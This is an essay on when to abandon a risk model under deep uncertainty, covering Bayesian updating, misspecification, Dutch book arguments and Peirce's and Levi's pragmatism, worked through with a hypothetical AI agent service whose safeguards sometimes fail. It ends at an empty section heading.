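# When to abandon a risk model: decision-making under deep uncertainty

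## Deep uncertainty, risk models and an example to work with

A risk model is a set of assumptions that assigns probabilities to harmful outcomes, given what people do. Insurers use risk models to price policies, and engineers use them to choose the height of a flood wall. The field of decision-making under deep uncertainty studies how to choose when nobody can be confident that such a model is right, or when people who must decide together cannot agree on one.

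An operator has to set staffing, prices and safety limits for months at a time, so it needs a view of what can go wrong that doesn't change every day. That view may still be false, and a long run of success is only weak evidence that it is true. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told a congressional committee that he had "found a flaw" in his model of how the world works, after forty years or more in which the evidence for it had seemed to him very good. Anyone who bases decisions on one risk model (the working model) therefore needs some idea of when to drop it. They could drop it too readily in response to ordinary bad luck, or keep it too long and explain away the losses as they grow.

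### What makes uncertainty deep

The most widely used definition of deep uncertainty comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study by the American policy research institute RAND of policies whose effects extend decades into the future. Under this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that relate the main driving forces to one another, the probabilities to put into those models, and how to value the possible outcomes.

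RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes or the probabilities to put into it. This shorter definition leaves out disputes over values. Those disputes are real, but testing a model against events cannot settle them, so the shorter definition is more useful for risk models.

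Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel gave a different definition in a 2013 encyclopedia entry, and the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad start from it in *Tough enough?* (2022). It counts uncertainty as deep when people can list several plausible alternatives "without being able to rank the alternatives in terms of perceived likelihood", or, worse, when they know only that they do not know. This is a stricter test than RAND's. Suppose the members of a safety team all think one model is likelier than another but cannot agree whether the odds are two to one or fifty to one. RAND's definition covers them because they disagree about probabilities, but the encyclopedia's does not, because they can rank the models. The difference matters in practice because a team that can rank its models has at least a natural candidate for the working model.

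Both definitions cover one end of a longer scale. Walker and colleagues, in *Defining uncertainty* (2003), define uncertainty as any departure from complete deterministic knowledge of a system, and they grade these departures. Near the top of their scale, statistics describe the uncertainty adequately. Lower down, people can describe a range of outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Below that, they know neither the mechanisms nor the statistics, and at the bottom they do not even know what they are missing. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the scale has no obvious place for someone who holds several probability distributions and has no justification for choosing one, or for someone who has failed to think of a possibility. These two cases matter most in deciding whether to abandon a model.

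### Outcomes, listed models and unlisted ones

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, summarizes a cleaner division that goes back to the economists Hansen and Marinacci (2016). Risk, in this narrow sense, is uncertainty about the outcome when a single model supplies the probabilities. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model on a list is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the case in which none of the models under consideration is correct.

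A roll of a fair die involves only risk. The standard illustration of ambiguity is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each choice is sensible by itself, since the preferred bet has a known chance of winning, but no single set of probabilities fits both. Preferring red to black means treating black as less likely than red. Yellow wins in both of the other two bets, so preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means treating black as more likely than red. Ellsberg held that a fully rational person could choose this way, and whether he was right is still disputed.

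Even so, the urn is an easy case, because one of the 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow must be the true one. Formenti calls this a luxury that serious decisions about war, health or the economy seldom offer. Most forecasters of Channel Tunnel traffic, for example, left out competition from cheap airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make. A planner who had spread probability carefully over all their forecasts would still have expected far too many passengers, because most of the forecasts shared the same mistake.

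Standard decision theory has mostly assumed that this problem doesn't arise. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) traces the habit to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 took the correct model to be among those the decision-maker had put forward, even though nobody knows which one it is. But every model simplifies and is therefore literally false, so a rule of abandoning false models would leave nobody with any. The paper quotes the statistician George Box, who wrote in 1976: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." A model's errors matter if they would change the decision.

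### Small worlds and large ones

Leonard Savage gave the standard argument for maximising expected utility in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). An outcome's utility is a number for how good the decision-maker judges it to be, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. The result holds even for someone who has never thought about probability.

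Savage also limited where his theory applies, though his followers have not always kept to that limit. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory where people cannot look far enough ahead. He used the proverb "Look before you leap" for his own approach and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposing one, in a passage that his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore uses the two proverbs to define small and large worlds. A small world is one where people can always look before they leap, while a large world has some bridges that they cannot cross until they come to them.

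This is because looking, on Binmore's reading, means going through every possible course of future evidence and asking what you would believe after seeing it. In a small world, a person can do this and adjust any answers that clash until they fit together. Only then do they have a prior, meaning the probabilities held before the evidence arrives, and that prior already contains their reaction to everything that could happen. Later learning involves little more than applying the answers they have already worked out. In a large world nobody can finish the exercise, and new evidence can make a person think of a possibility for the first time. No one blames Newton, for example, for not assigning any probability to the strange behaviour of objects near the speed of light.

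Misspecification and large worlds are closely related. Formenti likens the contrast between ambiguity and misspecification to Savage's contrast between the small world a person has described and the grand world they have not. Someone facing ambiguity trusts that enough evidence would lead them to believe one of the models on their list, while someone who fears misspecification does not trust this but uses the list anyway because they have nothing better.

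### An AI agent service with two risk models

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a service of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks for customers with little supervision. Safeguards such as filters and permission checks are meant to stop the agents from doing harm, but one occasionally fails. The company can run the service in two ways. Unrestricted operation earns 10 units of utility a month, minus 3 for each failure. Restricted operation, which confines the agents to a few harmless tasks, earns 3 units a month whatever happens.

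The company has two risk models. Under Model A, its working model, failures are independent of one another and average one a month. Under Model B they average four a month. Both use the Poisson distribution, the standard description of a count of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ failures in a month is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

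Since each failure reduces utility by the same amount, only the average number of failures matters for expected utility. Unrestricted operation is worth 10 − 3 × 1 = 7 a month if Model A is true, and 10 − 3 × 4 = −2 if Model B is true. Restricted operation is worth 3 under either model. So the company should run the service unrestricted under A and restrict it under B. Compared with the better choice, restricting the service when A is true loses 4 a month, and leaving it unrestricted when B is true loses 5.

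Single months are much less tidy than the averages.

| Failures in the month | Unrestricted operation earns | Probability under Model A | Probability under Model B | Likelihood ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 36.8% | 1.8% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 7 | 36.8% | 7.3% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.4% | 14.7% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.1% | 19.5% | 3.2 |
| 4 | −2 | 1.5% | 19.5% | 12.7 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.3% | 15.6% | 51 |
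| 6 or more | −8 or worse | 0.06% | 21.5% | 204 or more |

In a month with three or more failures, the company would have done better to restrict the service. About 8% of months are like this even if Model A is true. If Model B is true, about 24% of months have two failures or fewer, which makes unrestricted operation look like a good idea. A bad month alone is therefore a poor reason to call the model bad. This variation is plain risk, and a company that changed its model after every bad month would be reacting mostly to noise.

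The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a month's count is under one model than under the other. Four failures are about 12.7 times as probable under B as under A, while a month with no failures is about twenty times as probable under A. Under Bayes' rule, someone unsure between A and B should multiply their prior odds by this ratio to get their new odds. If a manager gave Model B one chance in ten before the month began, the prior odds were 1 to 9. After four failures the odds are 12.7 to 9, and the probability of B has risen to about 59%. A colleague who started at one chance in a hundred ends at about 11%. Both saw the same month and reasoned correctly, but they now disagree about which model is more probable. The example does not set a prior because people cannot agree on one under deep uncertainty.

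So far we have assumed that either Model A or Model B is true. Suppose instead that neither is, and that failures come in bursts because one successful attack spreads quickly among users. One month in ten brings ten failures, and the other nine bring none. The average is still one a month, and unrestricted operation is still worth 7. But under Model A, a month with ten or more failures should occur only about once in nine million months. If the burst happens to fall in the first month, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on B by about 52,000, and anyone who began with a modest prior on B will now restrict the service, giving up 4 a month. It would take four months without failures to cancel this update. B doesn't describe bursts either, but it gained because Bayes' rule can only shift belief among the listed models.

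Other errors in the list don't change the decision. If failures really average two a month, both models are false, but unrestricted operation earns 4 and is still the right choice. If the average rose above two and a third, the error would matter, because restricted operation would then earn more.

### Keeping, testing and replacing

One response is to assign probabilities to A, B and as many other models as anyone can think of, and to maximise expected utility across all of them. The rival response is to act on one model and plan in advance for abandoning it.

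That arrangement has five parts. The first is provisional acceptance, in which the company bases its decisions on Model A without claiming to believe it. The second is a test that regularly compares A's predictions with what happens, such as a monthly count of failures. The third is a threshold, fixed before the results come in, above which the discrepancy is considered too large to attribute to chance. The fourth is replacement. If the discrepancy passes the threshold, the company switches to another model, a change that Bayes' rule applied to the working model would not produce. (Someone who gives A a probability of one can never abandon it by Bayes' rule, because no likelihood ratio can change a probability of one.) The fifth is protection against error in the meantime. Model A may be false for months before any test reveals it, so the company has to choose safety margins that let it withstand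 those months.

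## Expected utility over many models

A company that maximises expected utility across many models never accepts Model A, so it needs no procedure for abandoning it. Under Bayes' rule, a model that predicts badly loses probability month by month, and so has less influence on decisions. The company doesn't have to set a threshold for dropping a model or choose a replacement, and a model that has lost probability can regain it if later evidence supports it.

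Using many models also suits the way organisations already work. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, describe having several models as the norm and don't think disagreement between them is necessarily bad. They worry about people who unknowingly treat inconsistent models as equivalent, or who argue from models whose specifications they haven't shared. Putting a probability on each model would at least make people write down how much weight they give it.

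### The calculation

Call the models $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and the evidence so far $D$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a \mid D) = \sum_i P(M_i \mid D) \sum_o P(o \mid a, M_i)\, u(o).$$

The inner sum is the average utility of the action's outcomes $o$ if model $M_i$ is true. The outer sum averages those results over the models, weighting each by its current probability. This probability is the model's prior times the probability of the evidence under that model, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the models add up to one.

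Suppose the company initially assigns a probability of 5% to Model B and 95% to Model A. Unrestricted operation then has an expected value of 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × (−2) = 6.55 a month, against 3 for restricted operation. If the probability of B is $p$, unrestricted operation is worth $7 - 9p$, which falls to 3 when $p$ reaches 4/9. To reach that point, the odds on B would have to rise from 1:19 to 4:5, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 15.2.

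A month with $k$ failures has a likelihood ratio of $4^k e^{-3}$. Each failure multiplies the odds on B by four, because B's average is four times A's. Every month also divides the odds by about twenty, because a month with no failures is that much less likely under B. A month with four failures has a ratio of 12.7, which raises B to 40%. Unrestricted operation is now worth 3.39, still narrowly the better option, so the company continues it. If the next month brings three failures, the combined ratio is 40.6 and B rises to 68%. Unrestricted operation is then worth only 0.87, and the company restricts the service. Neither month alone would have been enough. The company did not have to set a limit in advance on the number of failures over a given number of months.

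A manager who initially gave B a 1% probability would need a ratio of 79.2, so would still want to run the service unrestricted after seven failures in two months.

### Savage's axioms

Savage's theorem is the best-known justification for choosing by expected utility. It starts from a person's preferences among acts, not from probabilities. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and a state describes whatever the person is unsure about and cannot control.

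The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out Savage's six axioms in full. One requires that the person can rank all acts consistently. Another, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should make no difference to the choice between them. Two more let an observer infer beliefs from preferences. They say that how good an outcome is must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that which event a person would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The last two are more technical. The person must not be indifferent between everything, and it must be possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one small part never reverses a strict preference. Savage derived the person's probabilities and utilities from these six axioms.

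The popular choices in Ellsberg's urn problem violate the sure-thing principle. If a yellow ball is drawn, both bets in each pair have the same payoff, so that outcome should not affect either choice.

Some writers on climate policy reject the last axiom because it implies that no harm is so bad that even the smallest chance of it would rule out an otherwise better action. The theorem also requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform. For example, if one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", some act must produce that outcome on a cold day.

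For someone choosing a risk model, though, the bigger problem is that the axioms require only consistency. A company that was almost certain its agents would never fail could satisfy all six and still be badly wrong.

### Dutch books and changes of mind

Savage's axioms, as stated, apply to preferences at one moment, so Bayes' rule needs a separate defence. The usual one appeals to dynamic consistency. A decision-maker is dynamically consistent if, when a situation arises, they still want to do what they had planned to do in it.

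Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem acceptable to them but together guarantee them a loss. For example, someone might give Model A a 60% chance and Model B a 50% chance, although at most one of them can be true. They would then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if B is true. The two tickets would cost $1.10 in total and pay at most a dollar.

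A bookmaker can play the same trick over time on a company that breaks Bayes' rule. Suppose an auditor will eventually establish which of A and B is true. The company gives B a probability of 5%, and announces that it will treat B as certain after a month with exactly four failures, although Bayes' rule would still give A 60%. A bookmaker sells the company a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if A is true, and promises a refund unless the coming month has exactly four failures. The price is fair at the company's present probabilities. If the month does have four failures, the company considers the ticket worthless and gives it back to the bookmaker for nothing, losing 60 cents. In any other month it gets its money back.

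One more bet makes the loss certain. The company assigns a probability of 2.4% to a month with exactly four failures, so it should be willing to pay about a cent and a half for a ticket that pays 60 cents in such a month. The winnings would cancel the 60-cent loss, leaving the company about a cent and a half poorer whatever happens.

David Lewis devised this construction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general version. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves that in his setting, updating by Bayes' rule, being dynamically consistent and being immune to Dutch books are equivalent, provided that a person always gives every possible sequence of observations a nonzero probability.

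A company can decline to bet. The usual defence of the argument is that the bets only expose an existing fault, which is that the company's plans put two different values on the same ticket. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a better objection, that the bookmaker has to know the deviant rule in advance. If the company changes its mind in June in a way nobody could have foreseen in May, the bookmaker has no strategy that guarantees a profit at the company's expense. The argument therefore counts only against planning to break Bayes' rule, which is less than its proponents often claim. Gallow goes further and holds that Dutch book arguments for updating over time are invalid.

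Van Fraassen's objection only partly protects a company that plans to keep, test and replace a working model, because the company names its threshold in advance and may well name the new model too. The company therefore has to accept some exposure to Dutch books, but Weinstein shows that this exposure is small if replacements are rare.

### The price of finding out

Expected utility can also determine when it is worth paying or waiting to learn more, which a rule for replacing models has to handle separately. Information is valuable when it might change the decision. If a company assigns B a probability of 5% and could learn which model is true, it would run the service unrestricted under A and restrict it under B, earning 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 3 = 6.8 a month on average. Without the information it expects 6.55, so a perfect audit is worth 0.25 a month. After a month with four failures, the same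 audit is worth 2.0 a month because the company is much closer to being undecided.

Suppose the audit takes a month, during which the company must restrict the service. If the company begins the audit at the outset, it loses 3.55 in earnings and takes 15 months to recover them. After the month with four failures, it would lose only 0.39 and more than recover that in the first month after the audit. So a company that maximises expected utility will stop to investigate after a bad month, without needing a separate principle of caution.

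Expected utility can also favour running the service unrestricted when the probability of B is above 4/9, because that break-even point compares the two modes for a single month and leaves out the value of learning how often the safeguards fail. This matters if restricted operation provides no such evidence. After its seven failures, the company assigns B a probability of 68%, and one more unrestricted month would cost it 2.13 compared with restricting. But there is a 30% chance that the month brings at most one failure, which would justify continuing unrestricted. Averaged over all possible results, the trial month raises expected earnings by 0.63 for every month that follows, so a strict maximiser would run the trial if it expected to operate the service for at least four more months. If the company can get the same evidence in restricted operation, perhaps by having its own staff attack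 the safeguards, this argument no longer applies and the break-even point remains 4/9.

All of these sums assume that either A or B is true.

### A record that fits neither model

Suppose the company sees no failures for four months and six in the fifth. The likelihood ratio for the whole record is $4^6 e^{-15}$, or about 0.00125. The probability of B falls from 5% to under 0.01%, and the company becomes almost certain of A. Yet under A, a month with six or more failures should happen about once in 1,700 months.

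The arithmetic is correct. The month with six failures favours B by a factor of 204, but the four quiet months favour A by a factor of about 160,000. Only the total number of failures affects the comparison, so five months with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 failures would have left the company with the same probabilities. If six failures fall independently over five equally risky months, the chance that they all land in the same month is 1 in 3,125 under both A and B. The clustering is the strangest feature of the record, but it cancels out of the comparison. Checking whether A fits the record, without comparing it with B, can catch the problem.

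The company has not yet made a bad decision, since unrestricted operation earned 32 over those five months and restricted operation would have earned 15. But it now needs much more evidence before it will restrict the service. Starting from 5%, two months in a row with four failures each would have been enough. Now it would take four such months in a row, and in each of them the company would earn 5 less than if it had restricted the service.

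More data won't necessarily help. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined where beliefs end up when no model on the list is true. Under certain conditions they become confined to a particular set of models, which can have more than one member. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, state the result for a finite list and independent observations: beliefs settle on the models closest to the truth. If $p^*(x)$ is the true probability of an observation $x$ and $p_i(x)$ is its probability under model $i$, the distance is

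$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_x p^*(x) \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_i(x)}.$$

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model is exactly right and grows as the model assigns less probability to events that happen. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for infinite collections of models, so a long list of models does not guarantee reaching the truth.

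Which of A and B is closer to the truth depends only on $\mu$, the true average number of failures a month. The log odds on B change by an average of $\mu \ln 4 - 3$ a month, so the company will end up certain of A if $\mu$ is below about 2.16 and certain of B if it is above, however the failures are distributed. If failures come in the bursts described earlier, which average one a month, the company becomes certain of A, even though each burst is almost impossible under A. Berk also gave an example in which beliefs never converge. That would happen here if $\mu$ were exactly $3/\ln 4$. The two models would then be equally far from the truth, and the company would swing between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B forever.

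This matters very little with the utilities in the example. Unrestricted operation is the better choice up to an average of two and a third failures, but the company's beliefs switch from one model to the other at 2.16. If the true average lies between those figures, the company restricts the service when it shouldn't and loses about half a unit a month at most. This result relies on utility depending only on the number of failures. A company that could survive six separate failures but not six at once could grow more confident in A without any warning of simultaneous failures.

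Bervoets and colleagues also show that someone who breaks Bayes' rule can do better in these conditions. Their cautious learner moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives, and takes smaller steps as observations accumulate. Suppose that each month, failures have a 90% chance of following A's rate and a 10% chance of following B's. A Bayesian with only A and B on the list becomes certain of A. The cautious learner ends up with 90% on A and 10% on B, which gives the right forecast for every month. (The theorem assumes a finite number of possible observations, so one category would have to cover all very high counts.) When the list contains the true model, both learners find it. A Bayesian could match the cautious learner by adding every mixture of A and B to the list, and adding models is the obvious reply to any criticism that relies on the list being too short.

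### A longer list

This can work very well when someone has thought of a model that fits the data, even if its prior is small. Suppose the company had given a prior probability of just 1% to a third model, in which each month has a one-in-five chance of a burst, and a burst causes anything from one to ten failures with equal probability. After the record 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, the probability of that model would be about 90%. The company would still run the service unrestricted, because failures average only 1.1 a month under the new model, but it would now expect bursts and could prepare for them.

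Weinstein's coin example shows how hard it is to think of all the right hypotheses beforehand. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and its flips are independent must still give the next flip a 50% chance of heads after a hundred heads in a row. If they widen the prior to allow any fixed chance of heads, it can account for the hundred heads. But if the flips alternate between heads and tails, the widened prior leads them to conclude, with growing confidence, that the coin is an ordinary fair one, since half the flips are heads. Anyone watching would conclude that the coin alternates, perhaps because a conjuror is flipping it.

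A Bayesian can reply that the observer must have given alternation some small probability all along. Even one chance in a million would have been enough, because each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of alternation against a fair coin, which makes the two about equally likely after twenty flips. But the observer would need to have given a probability to every pattern that would change their mind. A hundred flips can come out in about $10^{30}$ ways, and if only one in a billion of these would prompt a new theory, the observer would still have to consider $10^{21}$ patterns before the first flip. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player decide on a complete strategy before the game starts. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a prior that covers every computable theory and favours the simpler ones, but nobody can compute it.

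The other remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, an extra entry on the list that stands for "none of the above". It lets the company doubt A and B at the same time, which Bayes' rule does not allow while they are the only models on the list. When somebody thinks of a new model, it can take its prior from the catch-all's share of the probability. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by Steele and Stefánsson, illustrates this with a tenant who wonders whether the rent will rise but has overlooked that the landlord might sell the flat. If the tenant had kept a place for "other ways in which the landlord affects my living arrangement", the new possibility would have been part of it.

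Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general account of what people have failed to think of. They argue that a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to understand "everything else", and the person lacks that grasp. They accept a more limited version that stands for whatever a person suspects they may have left out. This seems the right version for a company that knows its safeguards could fail in ways it hasn't imagined.

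Even the humbler version, "something we haven't thought of", makes no predictions. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the record under each hypothesis, and this one gives no probability for four quiet months followed by six failures. The company could make up a figure. Suppose it gives the catch-all a prior of 1%, with 5% on B and the rest on A. If it assumes the record had a one in a thousand chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to 53%. If it assumes one in a million, the probability falls to about 0.1%. The conclusion depends on the invented figure, and a company with good reasons for its figure would already have the beginnings of a proper model. The decision has the same problem, because nobody can say what unrestricted operation is worth under a hypothesis nobody has described.

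The company could still agree to raise the catch-all's probability whenever all its listed models have predicted badly. That is a sensible policy, but the company would again need a test of the models' predictions, a threshold for failure and a plan for replacing the models.

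## The pragmatist case for acting on one model at a time

If even a careful Bayesian needs a procedure for replacing models, the company might consider acting on a single model from the start. The best-developed defence of this approach comes from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that began in the United States in the 1870s and ties the meaning of ideas to their consequences for action. Pragmatists have argued that people can rely fully on a belief and still give it up later.

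### Belief as a habit

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce described belief as a habit that determines how a person will act when the occasion arises. He described doubt as an uneasy state that gives no such guidance, and he called the struggle to escape it inquiry.

Peirce held that inquiry needs "a real and living doubt", which usually comes from a surprise, and that it can start from any premises that nobody actually doubts. He was replying to Descartes, who had recommended beginning by doubting everything that anyone could doubt. Peirce objected that putting a sentence in the form of a question doesn't make anyone doubt it. On this view, six failures in a month, after four months with none, would be a reason to investigate Model A, but the mere possibility that it is false would not.

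Doubt also comes in degrees. In manuscripts from 1873, Peirce gave the example of an insurance buyer who will pay less for a policy if they think the insurer might go bankrupt. A Bayesian would agree with this, but not with Peirce's view that a buyer who is perfectly confident in the insurer has nothing to inquire into.

People can protect their confidence in a belief by avoiding evidence against it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce called this the method of tenacity. He thought it would fail in practice, because people notice that others hold different opinions and that those opinions may be as good as their own.

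### Certain but open to correction

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, turned Peirce's account into a formal theory. A person's full beliefs are what they take for granted, and a possibility is serious for them only if it is consistent with all those beliefs. *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga, 2003) explains that Levi thought people disregard the other logical possibilities entirely rather than giving them small probabilities. A company that fully believed Model A would disregard Model B in the same way.

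Full belief is stronger than a probability of one. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The coin will eventually land heads with probability one, but an endless run of tails is still possible. Someone who fully believes that the coin will land heads rules out that possibility.

Levi's position is less dogmatic than it sounds because he separated certainty, which means seeing no serious possibility of error now, from incorrigibility, which means being closed to any later change of mind. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, illustrates the difference with the American leaders who invaded Iraq in 2003. They presumably had no doubt beforehand that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, and many people who had shared that certainty later gave it up. On Levi's view, the leaders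 did not have to justify the belief to themselves, although they arguably owed the public and the United Nations a justification. The example also shows the danger of full belief, since anyone who considered the matter settled saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue.

Past failures can be a reason to doubt a current risk model, although Levi argued that past errors cannot cast doubt on our present beliefs. He was answering the objection that nobody should be certain now, because earlier generations were certain of many things that turned out to be false. He replied that we rely on our present beliefs to identify those errors. But a company whose last three risk models failed can identify the failures from its own records, without relying on the fourth model, so it can reasonably suspect that the fourth will fail too.

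### Adding a belief and giving one up

Levi called adding a belief "expansion". Some expansion is routine, as when the company believes whatever failure count its monitoring system reports. In other cases, people choose between rival answers to a question and must weigh the risk of error against the value of the information. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would never choose an answer, because leaving the question open is always safer.

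Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, derives a rule for this choice. A person should reject an answer $y$ if

$$Q(y) < q\,M(y).$$

Here $Q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $M(y)$ is the value of the information gained by rejecting it, scaled so that the values for all the answers add up to one. $q$, which lies between zero and one, measures how willing the person is to risk error to gain information.

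If the company that gives Model B a 5% probability would find rejecting either model equally informative, $M$ is one half for each. With $q$ at 0.2, the company should reject any model with a probability below 10%, so it rejects B and fully believes A. A more cautious company, with $q$ at 0.05, would reject only models below 2.5% and would keep both.

Once the company has rejected B, Bayes' rule cannot restore it, however many failures occur. The company first has to stop believing A, a step that Levi called contraction. This seems hard to justify, since someone certain that A is true would expect to lose a truth and perhaps to accept a falsehood later. Anyone aiming to reach the complete truth in the end could not take that risk. Olsson explains that Levi gave up this goal and asked people to avoid error only in their next change of belief. Contraction meets this requirement because it adds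 no beliefs. It does lose information, but a person may accept that loss to reach a better theory later.

Levi recognised two occasions for contraction. One is an observation that contradicts a belief. The company's engineers might trace six failures to a single attack that spread from customer to customer, although Model A assumes that failures are independent. The company would hold contradictory beliefs, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it could not use those beliefs to work out which of them to drop. Levi (2003), in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, conceded that nobody can escape this state by deliberate choice. People can, however, defend a routine that they designed while their beliefs were still consistent. This is a good argument for writing the replacement procedure before the working model fails.

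The other occasion for contraction is when someone proposes a rival theory worth considering. Contraction lets the company suspend judgment between A and the rival, so it can compare them without assuming A is true. If it then adopts the rival, it has replaced its working model.

Ten failures in a month are almost impossible under Model A, but they don't contradict it, so the company still needs a formal rule for how improbable a result must be before it drops the model.

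### From one probability to many

A company that reopens the question has to give B some probability again. Levi held that, besides their full beliefs, people have a standing rule for which probabilities to hold given any set of full beliefs. While they keep this rule, they learn from new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. But they may revise the standing rule if they have good reason to. Levi saw no sense in letting people choose freely among many priors and then binding them to their first choice forever.

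Choosing a prior can be represented as starting with every coherent probability and narrowing the set. Helzner (2011), in *Uncertainty in the Context of Pragmatist Philosophy and Rational Choice Theory*, connects this idea to Peirce's ban on blocking the path of inquiry. Helzner's example is an urn with a hundred black and white balls in an unknown ratio. A strict Bayesian must give the next ball a single probability of being black, and can do so by spreading probability over all the ratios and taking the average. Helzner is therefore unfair to the Bayesian in thinking that a single probability rules out every ratio but one, although all of them fit what the person knows. The difficulty is that nothing known about the urn favours one way of spreading the probability over another.

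The company's two managers have the same difficulty with Model B. One gives it a probability of 10% and the other 1%. Levi would represent their common ground as the set of all probabilities from 1% to 10%. After a month with four failures, the set runs from 11% to 59%. Unrestricted operation is worth 6.0 at 11% and 1.7 at 59%, compared with 3 for restricted operation. Levi's rule excludes an option only if no probability in the set makes it best, so both options remain. The managers need a further rule to choose between them, but they can at least see that the decision depends on a prior they don't share.

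### Accepting a model without believing it

The company can use Model A without believing it. In an 1898 lecture, Peirce claimed that belief has no place in science. Scientists, he said, merely add a proposition to the list of premises they intend to use, and they are ready to drop it as soon as experience opposes it. Christopher Hookway, in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, traces this claim partly to a worry that people with an interest in a theory's truth won't test it properly. He considers a microbiologist who invests her life savings in the commercial use of her discoveries. Hookway finds the worry excessive, because other scientists with no money at stake can still test the theory. A company that tests its own working model may have nobody without a stake in the result.

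The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a more practical account of acceptance in 1992. A builder might plan a project on the assumption that every cost will be at the top of its estimated range, but would still bet that the total will be lower. The builder accepts the assumption for one purpose without believing it. Similarly, the company could accept A when it sets prices and staffing, but not when it decides how much to spend on audits.

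Philosophers of science have disagreed about whether scientists should accept hypotheses. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they must, and that this requires value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The company's break-even probability for Model B likewise depends on how much each mistake would cost.

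Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, because the same vaccine might be given to a child or a monkey, and no single verdict on its safety could suit both the doctor and the vet. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting such a hypothesis. Levi's theory supports him, because it treats probability judgments as neither true nor false.

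Jeffrey's division of labour works well when scientists can supply the probabilities, but less well when they can't agree on them or suspect that every model on their list is wrong. Levi also objected that Jeffrey never lets people change their full beliefs, so Jeffrey can't explain how they could revise what they had taken for granted.

### The reference narrative

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King recommend organising decisions around a reference narrative, a story about how a person or organisation realistically expects things to go. They treat risk as anything that could stop the story from coming true. Unlike Model A, a reference narrative doesn't need to contain probabilities.

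One example is Barack Obama's decision whether to send special forces to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism* (Stein, 2024) recounts that Obama's advisers put the probability that bin Laden was there at anywhere from 30% to 95%. Obama called it a coin flip, and later complained that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". Stein adds that the advisers had confused the probability that bin Laden was there with their confidence in their own estimates. The estimates still had some use, because if the raid was worth ordering even at 30%, the disagreement did not affect the decision.

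Stein recommends treating responses to threats as provisional and learning by trial and error. But a simple story can hide uncertainty. When President George H. W. Bush called Saddam Hussein "another Hitler" after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, he made a complicated situation look familiar. Stein also points out that feedback in an uncertain world is slow and ambiguous, so people can stay overconfident for a long time.

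Kay and King give no rule for deciding when a narrative has failed, which is therefore a serious weakness. If the company's narrative were "our safeguards work and failures are rare", its managers could dismiss four failures in a month as bad luck and six as the work of one unusually clever attacker. Model A at least gives each of those months a probability, which the managers can compare with a limit they set beforehand.

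### Does acceptance waste information?

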